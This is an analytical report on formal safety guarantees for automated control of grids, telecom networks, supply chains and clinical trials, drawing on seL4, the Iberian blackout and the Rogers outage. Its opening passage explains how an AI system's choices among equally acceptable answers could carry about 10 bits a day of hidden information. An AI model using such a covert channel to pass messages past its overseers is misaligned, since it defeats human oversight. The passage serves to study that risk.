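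This answer works, but only for unusual tasks. If 1,023 different delivery schedules would all be acceptable, the system's choice among them, or its refusal to choose, can carry 10 bits. At one schedule a day, that is 10,000 bits over a thousand days, more than a kilobyte and enough for a few paragraphs of text. The defenders would accept a limit on the number of bits where a unique answer is impossible. They have not estimated how much valuable work would remain. They argue only that many valuable domains are well enough understood and that many narrow applications can add up.

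### Verified software and its attackers

In software, which ARIA's programme has since turned to, a guarantee can hold even against people trying hard to defeat it. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows. Later proofs showed that a program cannot use the kernel to change data it has no right to change.

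The US defence research agency DARPA then tried the approach on vehicles in its HACMS programme (2012 to 2017). Teams rebuilt the software of a small drone and a Boeing helicopter using seL4 and other verified components. DARPA hired professional attackers and gave them the source code, but they could not take over the rebuilt drone. In a later test on the helicopter, the attackers started with control of a part of its computer that was not needed for flying, but could not reach the flight controls from there.

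Supporters cite HACMS as evidence that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs. As with any red-teaming, the attackers' failure is only weak evidence that every exploitable bug was eliminated. The proofs are better evidence, but they cover only the verified code and hold only under their assumptions.

The proofs work because an attacker can reach the kernel only through its interface. A network packet of 1,500 bytes has 12,000 bits, so there are about 10³⁶¹² possible packets. A proof can cover all of them by showing how the program treats each type, as the proof for the tank covered every volume in two cases. It doesn't matter who sent the packet or why, so we can model the attacker as someone who may send anything. That model would be far too broad for a chatbot's reader, but it works for the kernel because the kernel can safely refuse any request.

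A refusal protects data, but it doesn't keep a service running. An attacker who floods a drone's radio link can cut off its pilot without violating any proven property. The flood uses up capacity the system needs, so a guarantee of service would require a limit on the flood.

Attackers next target the assumptions about hardware. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, a few hundred lines of assembly code and the processor all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors, but the proofs still assume that the hardware works correctly, so they don't cover the bit-flipping attacks on memory described earlier. They also don't cover how long operations take, and a program can sometimes work out another program's secrets from small differences in timing. A kernel also can't detect whether an authorised user has been tricked into handing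 over a password. All of these attacks bypass the interface that the proof describes.

### Limits on what people can do

The cases so far suggest that, instead of requiring "little strategic behaviour", we should require that the modeller can list every way people can affect the system and set a limit on each that holds regardless of what they want. The controller then needs a safe and useful action for everything people might do within those limits. In the case of the tenant who wraps the thermometer in a cold cloth, a locked case over the thermometer would help more than any study of what tenants want, because it limits tampering whatever the motive.

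This requirement is stricter than it looks, because people can also do harm by doing nothing. The federal investigators concluded that some sellers in California had driven up prices by offering electricity at far above its cost, which in effect withheld it. Every such offer was within the seller's physical limits. Software rarely has this problem, since a kernel doesn't depend on its attackers' cooperation, but a grid does depend on its generators and a factory on its suppliers. In those domains, a set that contains everything people might do includes the case where everyone refuses to cooperate, and no controller can keep the system safe in that case.

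Spare capacity can cover part of the gap. Suppose a region needs 40,000 MW and has 44,000 MW of generation. A company that owns 5,000 MW can cause a shortage by withholding it. If no company owns more than 3,000 MW, none can cause a shortage alone, and the proof can hold even if any one company withholds all its capacity. Two companies acting together could still withhold 6,000 MW, so the proof must assume that they won't. Meters can't detect a deal between companies, so that assumption depends on contracts, penalties and a regulator who looks for collusion.

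## Assessing electricity grids and telecommunications networks

Electricity grids and 5G networks were two of the four domains that Dalrymple first proposed for demonstrations. Each industry has some tasks that pass nearly every check and others that fail several, although engineers' good simulators and decades of records make both industries look easy to model.

### What grid operators know well

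The physics of a transmission network, the high-voltage part of a grid, is settled. For a line with little resistance, the power it carries in megawatts is

P = V₁V₂ sin δ / X,

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at its two ends in kilovolts, X is its reactance in ohms (its opposition to changes in the current), and δ is the angle by which the voltage wave at one end leads the wave at the other. A 400 kV line with a reactance of 40 ohms and an angle of 10° carries 695 MW. Nobody fitted this equation to past data, and it holds whatever customers do.

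Supply also has to match demand plus losses at every moment. Any shortfall draws stored energy from the spinning generators and slows them down, so every operator can see the grid's frequency fall.

A dispatch controller's actions have clear limits. A generator has a minimum output, a maximum output and a limit on how fast its output can change, and a battery can't deliver more than its rating. Grid operators also know the state of the transmission network fairly well. State estimation software combines thousands of meter readings with the circuit equations to calculate the voltage at each substation. Because there are more readings than unknowns, the software can also identify a meter whose readings are inconsistent with the rest.

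These strengths are enough for some useful proofs. Suppose two lines, each rated at 1,000 MW, supply a region that imports 900 MW. If one line trips, meaning its protection disconnects it, the other carries all 900 MW and stays within its rating. A controller that keeps imports at or below 1,000 MW is therefore safe against the loss of either line.

But suppose the region also has solar plants producing 400 MW, and the lightning strike that trips the line disturbs the voltage so much that all of them shut down. The region now needs 1,300 MW from a line rated at 1,000. The circuit equations predict this overload correctly. The mistake was the unstated assumption that the solar plants would keep running.

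### Inverters that don't match their models

Solar plants, batteries and most new wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output into alternating current synchronised with the grid. An inverter's software settings largely determine whether it keeps running through a disturbance, and these settings cannot be derived from the laws of physics.

In *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025), NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of North America's grids, analysed ten disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total. Planners had not predicted such events. More worryingly, NERC reported that its own studies could not reproduce them even after they had happened.

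One reason is that the models often had different settings from the real plants. For 150 plants, NERC compared the settings that owners said they had installed with those in the models that planners use to study a whole interconnected grid.

| Setting | Field and grid-wide model match |
|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency at all | 87% |
| How strongly it responds to high frequency | 30% |
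| How strongly it responds to low frequency | 46% |
| How far frequency must fall before it responds | 35% |
| How far frequency must rise before it responds | 33% |
| Low voltage at which it enters its emergency mode | 27% |
| High voltage at which it enters its emergency mode | 37% |

The models look good only in the first row. Most of the numbers in the other six rows are wrong, and those numbers determine what a plant does in a disturbance. Some mismatches may be small, and some of the owners' answers may be wrong too, since several owners relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. But owners who don't know their own plant's settings can't support an assumption about them.

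For those six settings, the values in the owners' model files matched those in the field only 38% to 52% of the time, so many of the errors arose before planners received anything. The validation check would have exposed these mismatches with little effort, because comparing two lists of settings doesn't require a simulator.

Correct settings would still not be enough for a proof. Manufacturers often protect trade secrets by supplying their most detailed inverter models as compiled code, which planners can run but a verifier can't analyse. Five manufacturers account for 83% of the capacity in NERC's data, so agreements with them would give verifiers access to the models for most of the fleet. The same concentration means that one faulty software update could affect plants across a continent.

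Until then, a modeller can assume that any of these plants may shut down at any time. In the example, imports would have to stay at or below 600 MW so that the surviving line could also replace the 400 MW lost from the plants. If inspectors establish that plants producing 300 MW will keep running, the limit rises to 900 MW. An operator can compare the cost of the inspection with the value of the extra 300 MW of import capacity.

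### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the association of European transmission operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years. It was also the first caused by excessive voltage. A 49-member expert panel found many interacting causes in its final report, published in March 2026.

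Reactive power flows back and forth between electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the nearby voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Under Spanish rules, most renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a common measure of that ratio, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of ordinary power. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at this power factor the plants would have absorbed about 100 MVAr less reactive power after the cut.

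ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, gives the sequence that followed. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation near Granada disconnected because of high voltage. This generation had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, so losing it raised the voltage further. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada trip, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened.

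The boundary check involves working out where a harm would move if the specification were met perfectly. Half an hour before the blackout, operators damped oscillations in the grid by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that this worked but also raised the voltage. The automatic defence plans also operated as intended, but their designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation, in which frequency falls and disconnecting customers helps. When voltage is too high, disconnecting customers can push it higher.

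The Granada trip shows how measuring a proxy for the state can mislead. Just before the trip, the transformer's 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, 4.5% above nominal and below even Portugal's limit of 420 kV. But the relay that disconnected the plants measured the 220 kV side, where the transformer's fixed setting made the voltage higher relative to nominal, and it tripped at 10% above nominal. A specification that limited only the 400 kV voltage would have been satisfied while the cascade began.

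Albustami and Taha developed a method that calculates whether each possible event would bring the voltage at any relay to that relay's trip setting. On four test grids with 185 events, it flagged all 55 that caused further trips within a second, and none of the 122 events it declared safe did so. These outcomes came from a detailed simulator with the same relay settings, so they show that the method agrees with the simulator, but not whether the simulator agrees with a real grid. The length of time checked also mattered. One event that the method had cleared for two seconds tripped all four plants on its test grid between 2.4 and 2.9 seconds after it happened.

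The method also depends heavily on data. When Albustami and Taha gave it only the measurements available on the transmission side, there was too little data to draw any conclusion about safety for 98% of the plants. Existing state estimation does not cover the relays that control whether a plant stays connected.

Spain did have shunt reactors, which are coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had to switch in the rest by hand, which takes minutes, and the cascade lasted 24 seconds. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and warns that rapid switching can outpace control-room software that reassesses the grid every five or ten minutes. Iberdrola and Endesa, two electricity companies with a stake in who is blamed,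 paid for that review, but ENTSO-E also found manual switching too slow.

The simulators did less well before the blackout than after it. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel's static models reproduced only 3–4 kV of the 16–17 kV by which the voltage at Granada rose in about a minute. Static models calculate where voltages settle, so this is a poor test of dynamic models. Albustami and Taha also simulated an artificial grid with 2,000 nodes, which collapsed in much the same sequence as Spain's. When they made the renewable plants respond to voltage, no plant tripped. The simulation is good evidence about the mechanism but weak evidence that a simulator would have predicted the blackout, because they chose the grid's conditions after reading the report. Even then, the simulated voltages rose more slowly than the real ones.

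The easiest check, reading the relay settings at power plants, might have been the most useful. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left a margin of 5 kV at most. The panel also found that some plants had set their relays to trip below the level the rules required, and that some relays tripped without the required delay. A model based on the rules would have been wrong about those plants, and an inspector could have discovered this years earlier.

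Incentives also contributed to the blackout in Spain, even if nobody acted in bad faith. Schedule changes in the electricity market caused fast swings in output, and conventional generators faced no financial penalty for missing their reactive power targets. In California, traders' false schedules mostly affected prices, whereas in Spain ordinary responses to the market affected voltage. Spain's regulator, the CNMC, has since opened proceedings against several companies. *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (El Español, 2026) reported on 3 December that the regulator had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements.

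Even the investigators could not fully reconstruct the incident. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that some owners had no fault records and that many clocks were not synchronised accurately enough to establish the order of events. A live controller would have had far less information than the panel, which had eleven months to investigate.

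### Loads and rooftop solar panels

Grid operators know least about the low-voltage network that runs along streets and into homes. In Spain, neither the transmission operator nor the local network companies monitored or controlled most solar installations smaller than 1 MW. During the last minute before the cascade, net demand from local networks rose by about 317 MW. The panel attributed this partly to rooftop solar systems that had switched off and partly to appliances, which tend to draw more power at higher voltage.

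A common model for appliances is

P = P₀ (V/V₀)ᵃ,

where P₀ is the demand at the normal voltage V₀ and a is a fitted number. With a = 1.2, the panel's summer value for homes, a 5% rise in voltage increases demand by 6%. But a substation meter shows only demand minus solar output. As with the two pollutants in the pond, nobody can recover the two parts from their total. The difference matters, because appliances draw less again as soon as the voltage falls, while solar panels that have switched off usually wait several minutes before they reconnect.

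Dalrymple suggested the task of keeping network models up to date as people install solar panels. A proof could show that an updated model is consistent with the company's records, but it could not reveal unregistered panels, so this task depends more on better data than on better proofs.

One of ARIA's pilots works on the same part of the grid. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in Great Britain. The team considers central control infeasible because it would need too much computing and communication. It proposes using many AI agents that learn by trial and error, and wants to add the safety guarantees that such agents lack. ARIA's programme page gives no results for this pilot, or for those on energy decision support and energy saving in radio networks.

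A narrow version of the task looks feasible. Suppose a street's transformer can supply 500 kW, the homes' demand apart from car charging never exceeds 250 kW, and each car charger draws 7 kW. A controller that runs at most 35 chargers at once adds at most 245 kW, so the total stays below 500 kW no matter when people drive. If residents then install 20 chargers outside the scheme, the total can reach 635 kW, and the guarantee fails even though the controller has not changed. A meter on the transformer would detect this, but many street transformers don't have one.

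Averages are also less reliable here than they were for the town's baths. If households charge their cars when they get home, demand is spread out, but a controller that lowers the price of electricity at midnight can start every charger in the street in the same minute.

### Which grid tasks are suitable

Dispatch on a transmission network is the best candidate for a formal guarantee, with a specification that power lines stay within their limits over the next few minutes. The model has to include the possibility that every uninspected inverter plant shuts down, and the region needs enough spare capacity to cope if that happens.

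Fast voltage control is harder. In a grid like Spain's in 2025, a proof would have needed relay settings that some owners had got wrong and plant voltages that the operator couldn't see. Neither gap requires new science to close, so the task could become suitable for formal guarantees once people inspect the plants and install the meters.

Restarting a grid after a blackout is currently a poor candidate for formal guarantees. After Spain's blackout, several attempts to restart regions from local power stations failed. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports the CNMC's warning that the restoration process has never been tested in full. A model of it could therefore be checked against almost nothing except that blackout.

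| Check | Has it | Appears to have it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary and harm | Limits on line flows | A full definition of a secure grid | Damping Spain's oscillations raised its voltage |
| Dynamics | Circuit laws, balance of supply and demand | Accurate models of loads and inverters | NERC could not reproduce major disturbances |
| Measurement | State estimates for transmission networks | Knowledge of rooftop solar and of voltages inside plants | 98% of plants lacked enough data in tests by Albustami and Taha |
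| Actions | Bounded set-points | Fast control of voltage | Spain's operators switched shunt reactors by hand |
| Simulators | Mature software | Models of the plants as built | Six key settings matched in 27–46% of cases, according to NERC |
| Strategic behaviour | Meters and line ratings that limit the effect of false schedules | Generators that reliably follow the rules | No penalty in Spain for missing reactive power targets |

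### Router configuration

Optimising a telecommunications network can mean reconfiguring the routers that forward data or allocating radio channels to phones. A mobile operator does both, but verifying one has little in common with verifying the other.

A router follows rules in a configuration file and in tables that its software builds from that file, and the operator can read all of them. Suppose a router sends data for addresses beginning with 10.1 to one neighbour and data for all other addresses beginning with 10 to another. These rules cover 16,777,216 addresses, but a verifier needs to check only two cases, the 65,536 addresses beginning with 10.1 and the rest. It can trace each case from router to router and prove, for example, that no data from the guest network can reach the payroll server.

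Equipment failures add to the cases a proof must cover. In a network with 1,000 links, covering any single link failure takes 1,001 cases, including the one with no failure. Covering any two failures adds 499,500 more, so verifiers need ways to discard the combinations that can't affect the result.

Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, runs a verifier called Hoyan on its global network. When Fangdan Ye and colleagues described Hoyan in *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (2020), the company had used it for over two years and relied on it for all critical configuration checks and updates on that network. Hoyan simulates how routes spread across the whole network and uses formal modelling only for small sets of uncertainties. Ye and colleagues credit it with cutting the failure rate of updates by more than half in 2019.

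Routers from different manufacturers handle the same instructions differently, so a model based on the published standards made wrong predictions. Hoyan compares its predicted routes with those on the live routers, and its accuracy approached 100% after the team corrected roughly ten such differences. NERC found the same kind of mismatch between model and equipment in electricity grids. A grid planner has to write to hundreds of plant owners to discover it, whereas a network operator can check for it daily with software.

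Other companies also influence the routes, because each network on the internet announces which addresses it can reach, and some announcements are false. An operator can filter these announcements and prove that the filter handles every possible one, much as the proofs about seL4 cover every possible request.

### The Rogers outage

On 8 July 2022 the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile, home phone and internet services for about a day, which affected more than 12 million customers. Staff had removed a filter from some routers while tidying up configuration files. According to the Canadian telecommunications regulator's *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, a flood of routing information then reached the core routers, which crashed within minutes. BTW Media's *The routing change that silenced a national network* explains that this information was the full list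 of internet routes, which had leaked into a protocol that Rogers used for routes inside its own network.

Whether a configuration model would have caught this depends on the specification. The full list had about 900,000 routes in 2022. Suppose, for illustration, that Rogers's core usually carried 10,000 routes and could handle 100,000. A model without capacity limits calculates where data would go after every router has received all 910,000 routes. Every destination is still reachable in that state, so the configuration would satisfy a specification that requires reachability, even though the real routers crashed before reaching that state.

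Removing the filter would have immediately violated a specification that allowed only listed internal routes into the core, and checking that specification does not require a capacity figure. But someone has to think of the rule and remember what it is for, and the staff who removed the filter presumably did not see its purpose.

A limit on the number of routes is more robust because it catches a flood from any source. With a limit of 100,000, the change fails the check by a wide margin. But the figure is a closure relation, since a router's capacity depends on its memory, software version and other workload. The operator has to find that capacity through load tests and should set the limit well below the point where the router crashed.

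The limit can also be built into the equipment. *CRTC Report Explains the 'Catastrophic' Rogers Outage from 2022* (iPhone in Canada, 2024) quotes the finding that an overload limit on the core routers could have prevented the failure. According to the CRTC's *General Information*, Rogers has since told the regulator that it has adopted all the measures its consultants' report recommended.

The check on actions would also have flagged the change, because deleting a few lines of configuration is a small command with no obvious limit on its effects. Rogers originally rated the work as high risk, but an algorithm lowered the rating after the early phases went well. The faulty change came in the sixth of seven phases. The five earlier successes were weak evidence about that phase because it removed something different.

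### Sharing out radio channels

The physics of radio waves is as well established as that of circuits, but the signal that reaches a phone depends on every wall, tree and van on the way. Engineers therefore use a fitted curve for how signals weaken with distance, plus a random term for obstacles. That term often has a standard deviation of about 8 decibels, where 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power. With that spread, a transmitter strong enough for half the places at a given distance needs another 18.6 decibels, or 73 times the power, to serve 99% of them. The remaining 1% includes places such as steel lifts, where no realistic amount of power is enough.

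The most data that a channel can carry each second is

C = B log₂(1 + S/(I + N)),

where B is the width of the channel, S is the strength of the signal, I is interference from other transmitters and N is background noise. With a 20 MHz channel and a signal 15 times as strong as interference and noise together, C is 80 Mbit/s. If a lorry blocks 90% of the signal, C falls to 26. Interference also makes it hard to draw a boundary around one mast, since each mast's choice of channel and power is a disturbance for its neighbours.

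Phones measure the signal and report it to the controller, but the reports go out of date quickly. At 3.5 GHz, a common 5G frequency, the signal can change markedly over half a wavelength, or about 4 cm. A phone in a car at 120 km/h covers that distance in 1.3 milliseconds, so a report that is 5 milliseconds old describes the signal at a place the phone has already left. A phone could also exaggerate or understate its signal quality to get a larger share of the channel, and the controller would treat that claim as a measurement, as with the shops' orders in the rationing game.

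Dalrymple proposed allocating radio beams and channels so that transmitters use less energy. Nobody can prove for this task that every customer will have a good connection, because the network doesn't provide that even with everything switched on. An operator could prove narrower claims about its own equipment:

- Total transmitted power never exceeds the licensed limit.
- The transmitters that carry emergency calls never go to sleep.
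- Any sleeping transmitter wakes within ten seconds after its neighbours reach 70% of their capacity.

The operator can test the assumptions behind all three claims, but can only estimate statistically whether customers notice the difference. The second claim is also narrower than it sounds. During the Rogers outage, the masts kept transmitting, so many phones stayed attached to a network that couldn't connect them, and their owners couldn't reach the emergency services through a rival network.

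Managing the cables between the masts and the core network is easier than sharing out radio channels, because each cable has a fixed capacity and a meter at each end. Planning where to build masts over the next decade is harder than either, for the same reasons that planning transmission lines is hard.

| Check | Has it | Appears to have it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary and harm | Rules about where data and routes may go | A working network, defined as one where every destination is reachable | A model of the Rogers change without capacity limits meets that definition |
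| Dynamics | Forwarding rules in routers | Predictable radio signals | Going from 50% to 99% of places can take 73 times the power |
| Measurement | Router files and tables | Signal reports from phones | Out of date within about a millisecond at motorway speed |
| Actions | Limits on transmitted power | Harmless small edits to a configuration | Removing one filter crashed Rogers's core, according to CRTC |
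| Simulators | Models that operators compare with live routers | Models based only on published standards | Hoyan's team had to correct for manufacturers' differences |
| Strategic behaviour | Filters on other networks' announcements | Honest reports from phones | A phone can gain capacity by misreporting its signal |

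## Assessing supply chains, clinical trials and biological manufacturing

Dalrymple's other two proposed demonstrations were managing supply chains and optimising clinical trials. ARIA's 2024 call added bioreactors, the tanks in which living cells make vaccines and drugs. Of the three, clinical trials allow the cleanest guarantee, even though they seem the worst candidate because nobody knows what a new drug does to patients when it goes on trial.

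### Stock that exists only on the record

The accounting identity for a warehouse's stock is always true, but a controller reads the stock levels from a database, which is often wrong. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were inaccurate. Differences between stores accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the errors, so a company can't solve the problem by correcting the records at a few bad stores. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4%, which leaves most of the variation between similar products.

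The problem has persisted. Rekik, Rogelio and colleagues (2026) studied 24,000 products in 11 stores in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*. *Fix Broken Inventory Records to Grow Sales by 11%*, a summary by the industry group ECR Retail Loss, again gives an error rate of about 65%. The median error was 4 units where the record was too high and 3 units where it was too low. A drug warehouse that locks up and scans every box probably does better than a supermarket, but an assessor should ask for the results of a recent count.

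Small errors can have lasting effects. Suppose a shop's computer reorders a product when its stock record falls to 3 units, and the record is 4 units too high. When a customer buys the last unit, the record still shows 4. Nobody can buy another unit, so the record never falls to 3 and the computer never reorders. The shelf stays empty until somebody counts the stock.

To rule this out, the reorder point has to be at least as high as the largest possible overstatement. The median overstatement of 4 units doesn't establish that maximum, because half of the overstated records are wrong by at least that much. Monitoring sales can help. If customers buy an average of five units a day, independently of one another, the chance of a day without a sale is 0.7%, so two such days in a row are a good reason to send someone to check the shelf.

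### Lead times, demand and suppliers

Suppose a hospital uses between 5 and 20 vials of a drug a day, and the lead time, which is the time between an order and its delivery, is never more than 10 days. If the hospital always has at least 200 vials in stock or on order, it can't run out, because all of them will have arrived within 10 days and patients can't use more than 200 in that time. If the stock record may be up to 15 vials too high, the recorded total must be at least 215.

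The limit of 20 vials a day is reliable if something physical enforces it. For example, the hospital might have ten beds for patients who need the drug, and each patient can receive at most two vials a day. In a pandemic it might open 30 more beds, which would raise the limit to 80. Forecasts are a poor substitute for such a limit. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Why Pharma Supply Chains Are Turning to AI* (2026), an interview with a logistics consultant, gives error rates of 30–40% for the industry's forecasts. Even if that figure is right, it describes typical errors, and the largest could be bigger.

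With longer lead times, the hospital may have no ordering rule that is guaranteed to prevent both shortages and waste. If customs may delay a delivery until 40 days after the order, the hospital needs 800 vials in stock or on order. If demand then drops to 5 a day and all the orders arrive at once, the hospital would take about 160 days to use the last vial, but a vial keeps for only 120. The hospital can still get a guarantee against shortages if it is willing to throw some vials away, which is probably the right choice for a drug that keeps people alive.

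The lead time is also only a supplier's promise, and a supplier that expects to be late has a reason to hide the delay, since its customer might go elsewhere. Customers inflate their orders when they fear a shortage, as in the rationing games described earlier. A second supplier helps only if it doesn't depend on the same factory for an ingredient, and the hospital often can't find out whether it does. A safety case should therefore give much more weight to vials in the hospital's refrigerator than to vials on order.

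### What ARIA's pharmaceutical team found

ARIA's supply-chain team, led by the start-up HASH, held more than a hundred interviews in 2025 with over 80 professionals at more than 40 drug companies and related firms. According to its report, *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, much of the logic behind planning decisions exists only in experts' heads and in spreadsheets. Planners routinely adjust what their software recommends, because it assumes production times, yields and transport times that differ from the real ones. A modeller who copied the software's figures would repeat the mistake that NERC found in models of solar plants.

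The interviews also turned up constraints that an outsider would miss. Two packs of the same chemical may not be interchangeable, because countries approve, label and package drugs separately. Customs clearance times vary widely between countries. Some suppliers can't share data because their contracts or systems don't allow it, and others don't want to.

The team turned the processes it had documented into mathematical models. Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, argues in a post published by Ink & Switch that Petri nets suit this work. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places. A token might represent a batch of vaccine, and the places might be "in quarantine", "released" and "delivered". A transition moves tokens from one place to another only when all the required tokens are present.

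Suppose that the transition from quarantine to release needs both a batch and a token showing that the batch passed its test, and that deliveries can start only from "released". Then no sequence of events can deliver an untested batch. A verifier can confirm this by checking which transitions lead into each place, without simulating any deliveries. The proof assumes that the tokens match the real batches, so the guarantee fails if someone mislabels a box.

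More elaborate Petri nets let a quantity such as temperature change continuously while the batch moves. Suppose a vaccine must stay between 2 and 8 °C. If an insulated box leaves a cold store at 5 °C and warms by at most 0.1 °C an hour, it stays within the limit for at least 30 hours. A controller can send it on if the next cold store is at most 30 hours away, including the longest possible delay. If customs officers may hold the box for 48 hours, the controller can't send it.

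That refusal keeps spoiled vaccine away from patients but may leave them without any vaccine. "Never deliver a spoiled batch" is a good specification for a proof because the controller can always satisfy it by refusing. Refusing cannot satisfy "Always deliver on time", so a proof of that rule needs sound limits on everything from factory breakdowns to strikes. HASH/ARIA propose rules of both kinds. For planning factory capacity five to ten years ahead, they accept that a model can give only probability estimates that depend on its assumptions.

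Access to usable data was the most consistent obstacle. The team generated synthetic data to build prototypes, but such data contain only the problems their designers thought of. HASH/ARIA acknowledge that proper validation requires companies' own data, and they planned pilots with multinational firms for 2026. Because HASH sells software for this purpose, the obstacles it reports are stronger evidence than its enthusiasm.

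### Why a trial can guarantee an error rate

Suppose eight patients have a disease that nobody understands. A computer picks four of them at random to receive a new drug, and the other four receive a placebo. Only the four who took the drug recover.

If the drug does nothing for anyone, the same four patients would have recovered whichever four the computer picked to receive it. The computer was equally likely to choose any of the 70 possible groups of four from the eight patients, so the chance that it chose exactly those who recovered is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. A team that announces success only after such a result will be wrong about a useless drug at most 1.4% of the time. The British statistician Ronald Fisher set out this argument in 1935, using eight cups of tea instead of patients.

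The calculation uses no biology, so the number 70 stays the same even if some patients are much sicker than others or the disease is chaotic. The false-positive rate, the chance that a useless drug appears to work, is a property of the procedure, which the designer controls. The designer creates the uncertainty with a random-number generator and so knows its probabilities exactly, whereas in most domains the modeller has to estimate probabilities from records.

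For the same reason, a simulator of the procedure is unusually good evidence. To find the false-positive rate of a complicated design, a team can keep the patients' outcomes fixed, reassign the treatments at random a million times and count the false successes. The simulator needs no model of the disease, because it repeats the random assignment used in the real trial.

If applied to the disease, Dalrymple's criterion that the science should be "known in principle" would wrongly exclude this guarantee. The assessor should ask what the specification depends on, which here is the randomisation.

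### Looking at the results early

Most trials are much larger, and their statisticians divide the difference between the two groups by its standard error to get a number, z. In a large trial of a drug with no effect, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. Many trials use this range as their threshold for announcing an effect, good or bad.

Suppose the team also looks at the results halfway through, and stops if z passes the threshold. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing it at the first look and another 3.3% chance of passing it only at the second. The total chance of a false positive is therefore 8.3%, although each look on its own has a 5% error rate.

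A stricter threshold brings the total chance of a false result back to 5%. With two looks, a threshold of 2.18 gives a 2.9% chance of a false result at the first look and another 2.1% at the second. The British statistician Stuart Pocock published thresholds of this kind in 1977.

| Equally spaced looks | Error rate with a threshold of 1.96 | Threshold that restores 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.96 |
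| 2 | 8.3% | 2.18 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 2.41 |
| 10 | 19.3% | 2.56 |

The stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect. With two looks at the data, the team has to plan for about a tenth more patients to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, though the trial will often stop early and need fewer.

### Letting an AI system change the trial

ARIA's call proposed "dynamic optimisation" of trials, in which an AI system would change a trial while it runs. If the system could check the results and recruit patients without limit, the test statistic for any useless drug would eventually pass 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rules therefore have to limit how the system uses early results, but they can still leave it a surprising amount of freedom.

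One method splits the trial into two stages with different patients. Each stage produces a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as favourable to the drug if the drug does nothing. The team announces success only if

p₁ × p₂ ≤ c, where c = 0.0087.

If the drug does nothing, the chance that a p-value is at or below any number x is at most x. Once the first stage has produced p₁, success requires p₂ to be at or below c/p₁, and the chance of that is at most c/p₁, or 1 if c/p₁ is larger than 1. Averaging over all values of p₁ gives a total chance of at most

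c (1 + ln(1/c)) = 0.0087 × 5.74 = 0.05.

After the first stage, the AI system may choose how many more patients to recruit, from which hospitals, and what share of them should get the drug. The guarantee holds whatever it chooses, as long as it fixes these choices before the second stage starts and that stage assigns its patients at random, so nobody has to predict or understand the system's reasoning.

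The analysis also has to match the way the system assigned the patients. Suppose the system gives the drug to 50 of 100 winter patients and a placebo to the rest. Early results happen to favour the drug, so it gives the drug to 80 of 100 summer patients. The drug does nothing, but 50% of patients recover in winter and 80% in summer. Overall, 89 of the 130 patients on the drug recover, or 68%, compared with 41 of the 70 on the placebo, or 59%. The apparent benefit comes entirely from the season, and it disappears when the team compares patients within the same season.

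### What the error rate does not cover

When trials have a 5% error rate, more than 5% of the drugs that appear to succeed can be useless. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and the trials detect 80 of those. The trials will also wrongly find an effect for 5% of the 900 useless drugs. Half of these errors will make the drug look harmful, so about 22 useless drugs will look beneficial. More than a fifth of the apparent successes are then false.

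The trial also doesn't show what will happen to a particular patient. A drug that saves 20 patients in every 100 and kills 10 others produces the same difference in deaths as one that saves 10 and kills nobody. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the trial's results, because they never see the same patient both with and without the drug. The results may not apply to people outside the trial either. If the team excluded patients with kidney disease, randomisation provides no evidence about how those patients will react.

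Trials can also miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 in 1,000. Several hundred of a million later users could still have it.

A company can also exploit the procedure without breaking the rules of any single trial. If it runs 20 trials of a useless drug, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false success. Public registration of trials before they start makes it harder to hide the failed ones.

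### Dropout and adherence

Randomisation makes a trial's two groups comparable only at the start. Suppose a drug has no effect on recovery, so 100 of the 200 patients in each group would recover. The drug causes nausea, and 40 patients who are not recovering leave the drug group. Of the 160 who remain, 100 recover, or 62.5%, compared with 50% on the placebo. The drug now looks effective, even though the randomisation was done correctly.

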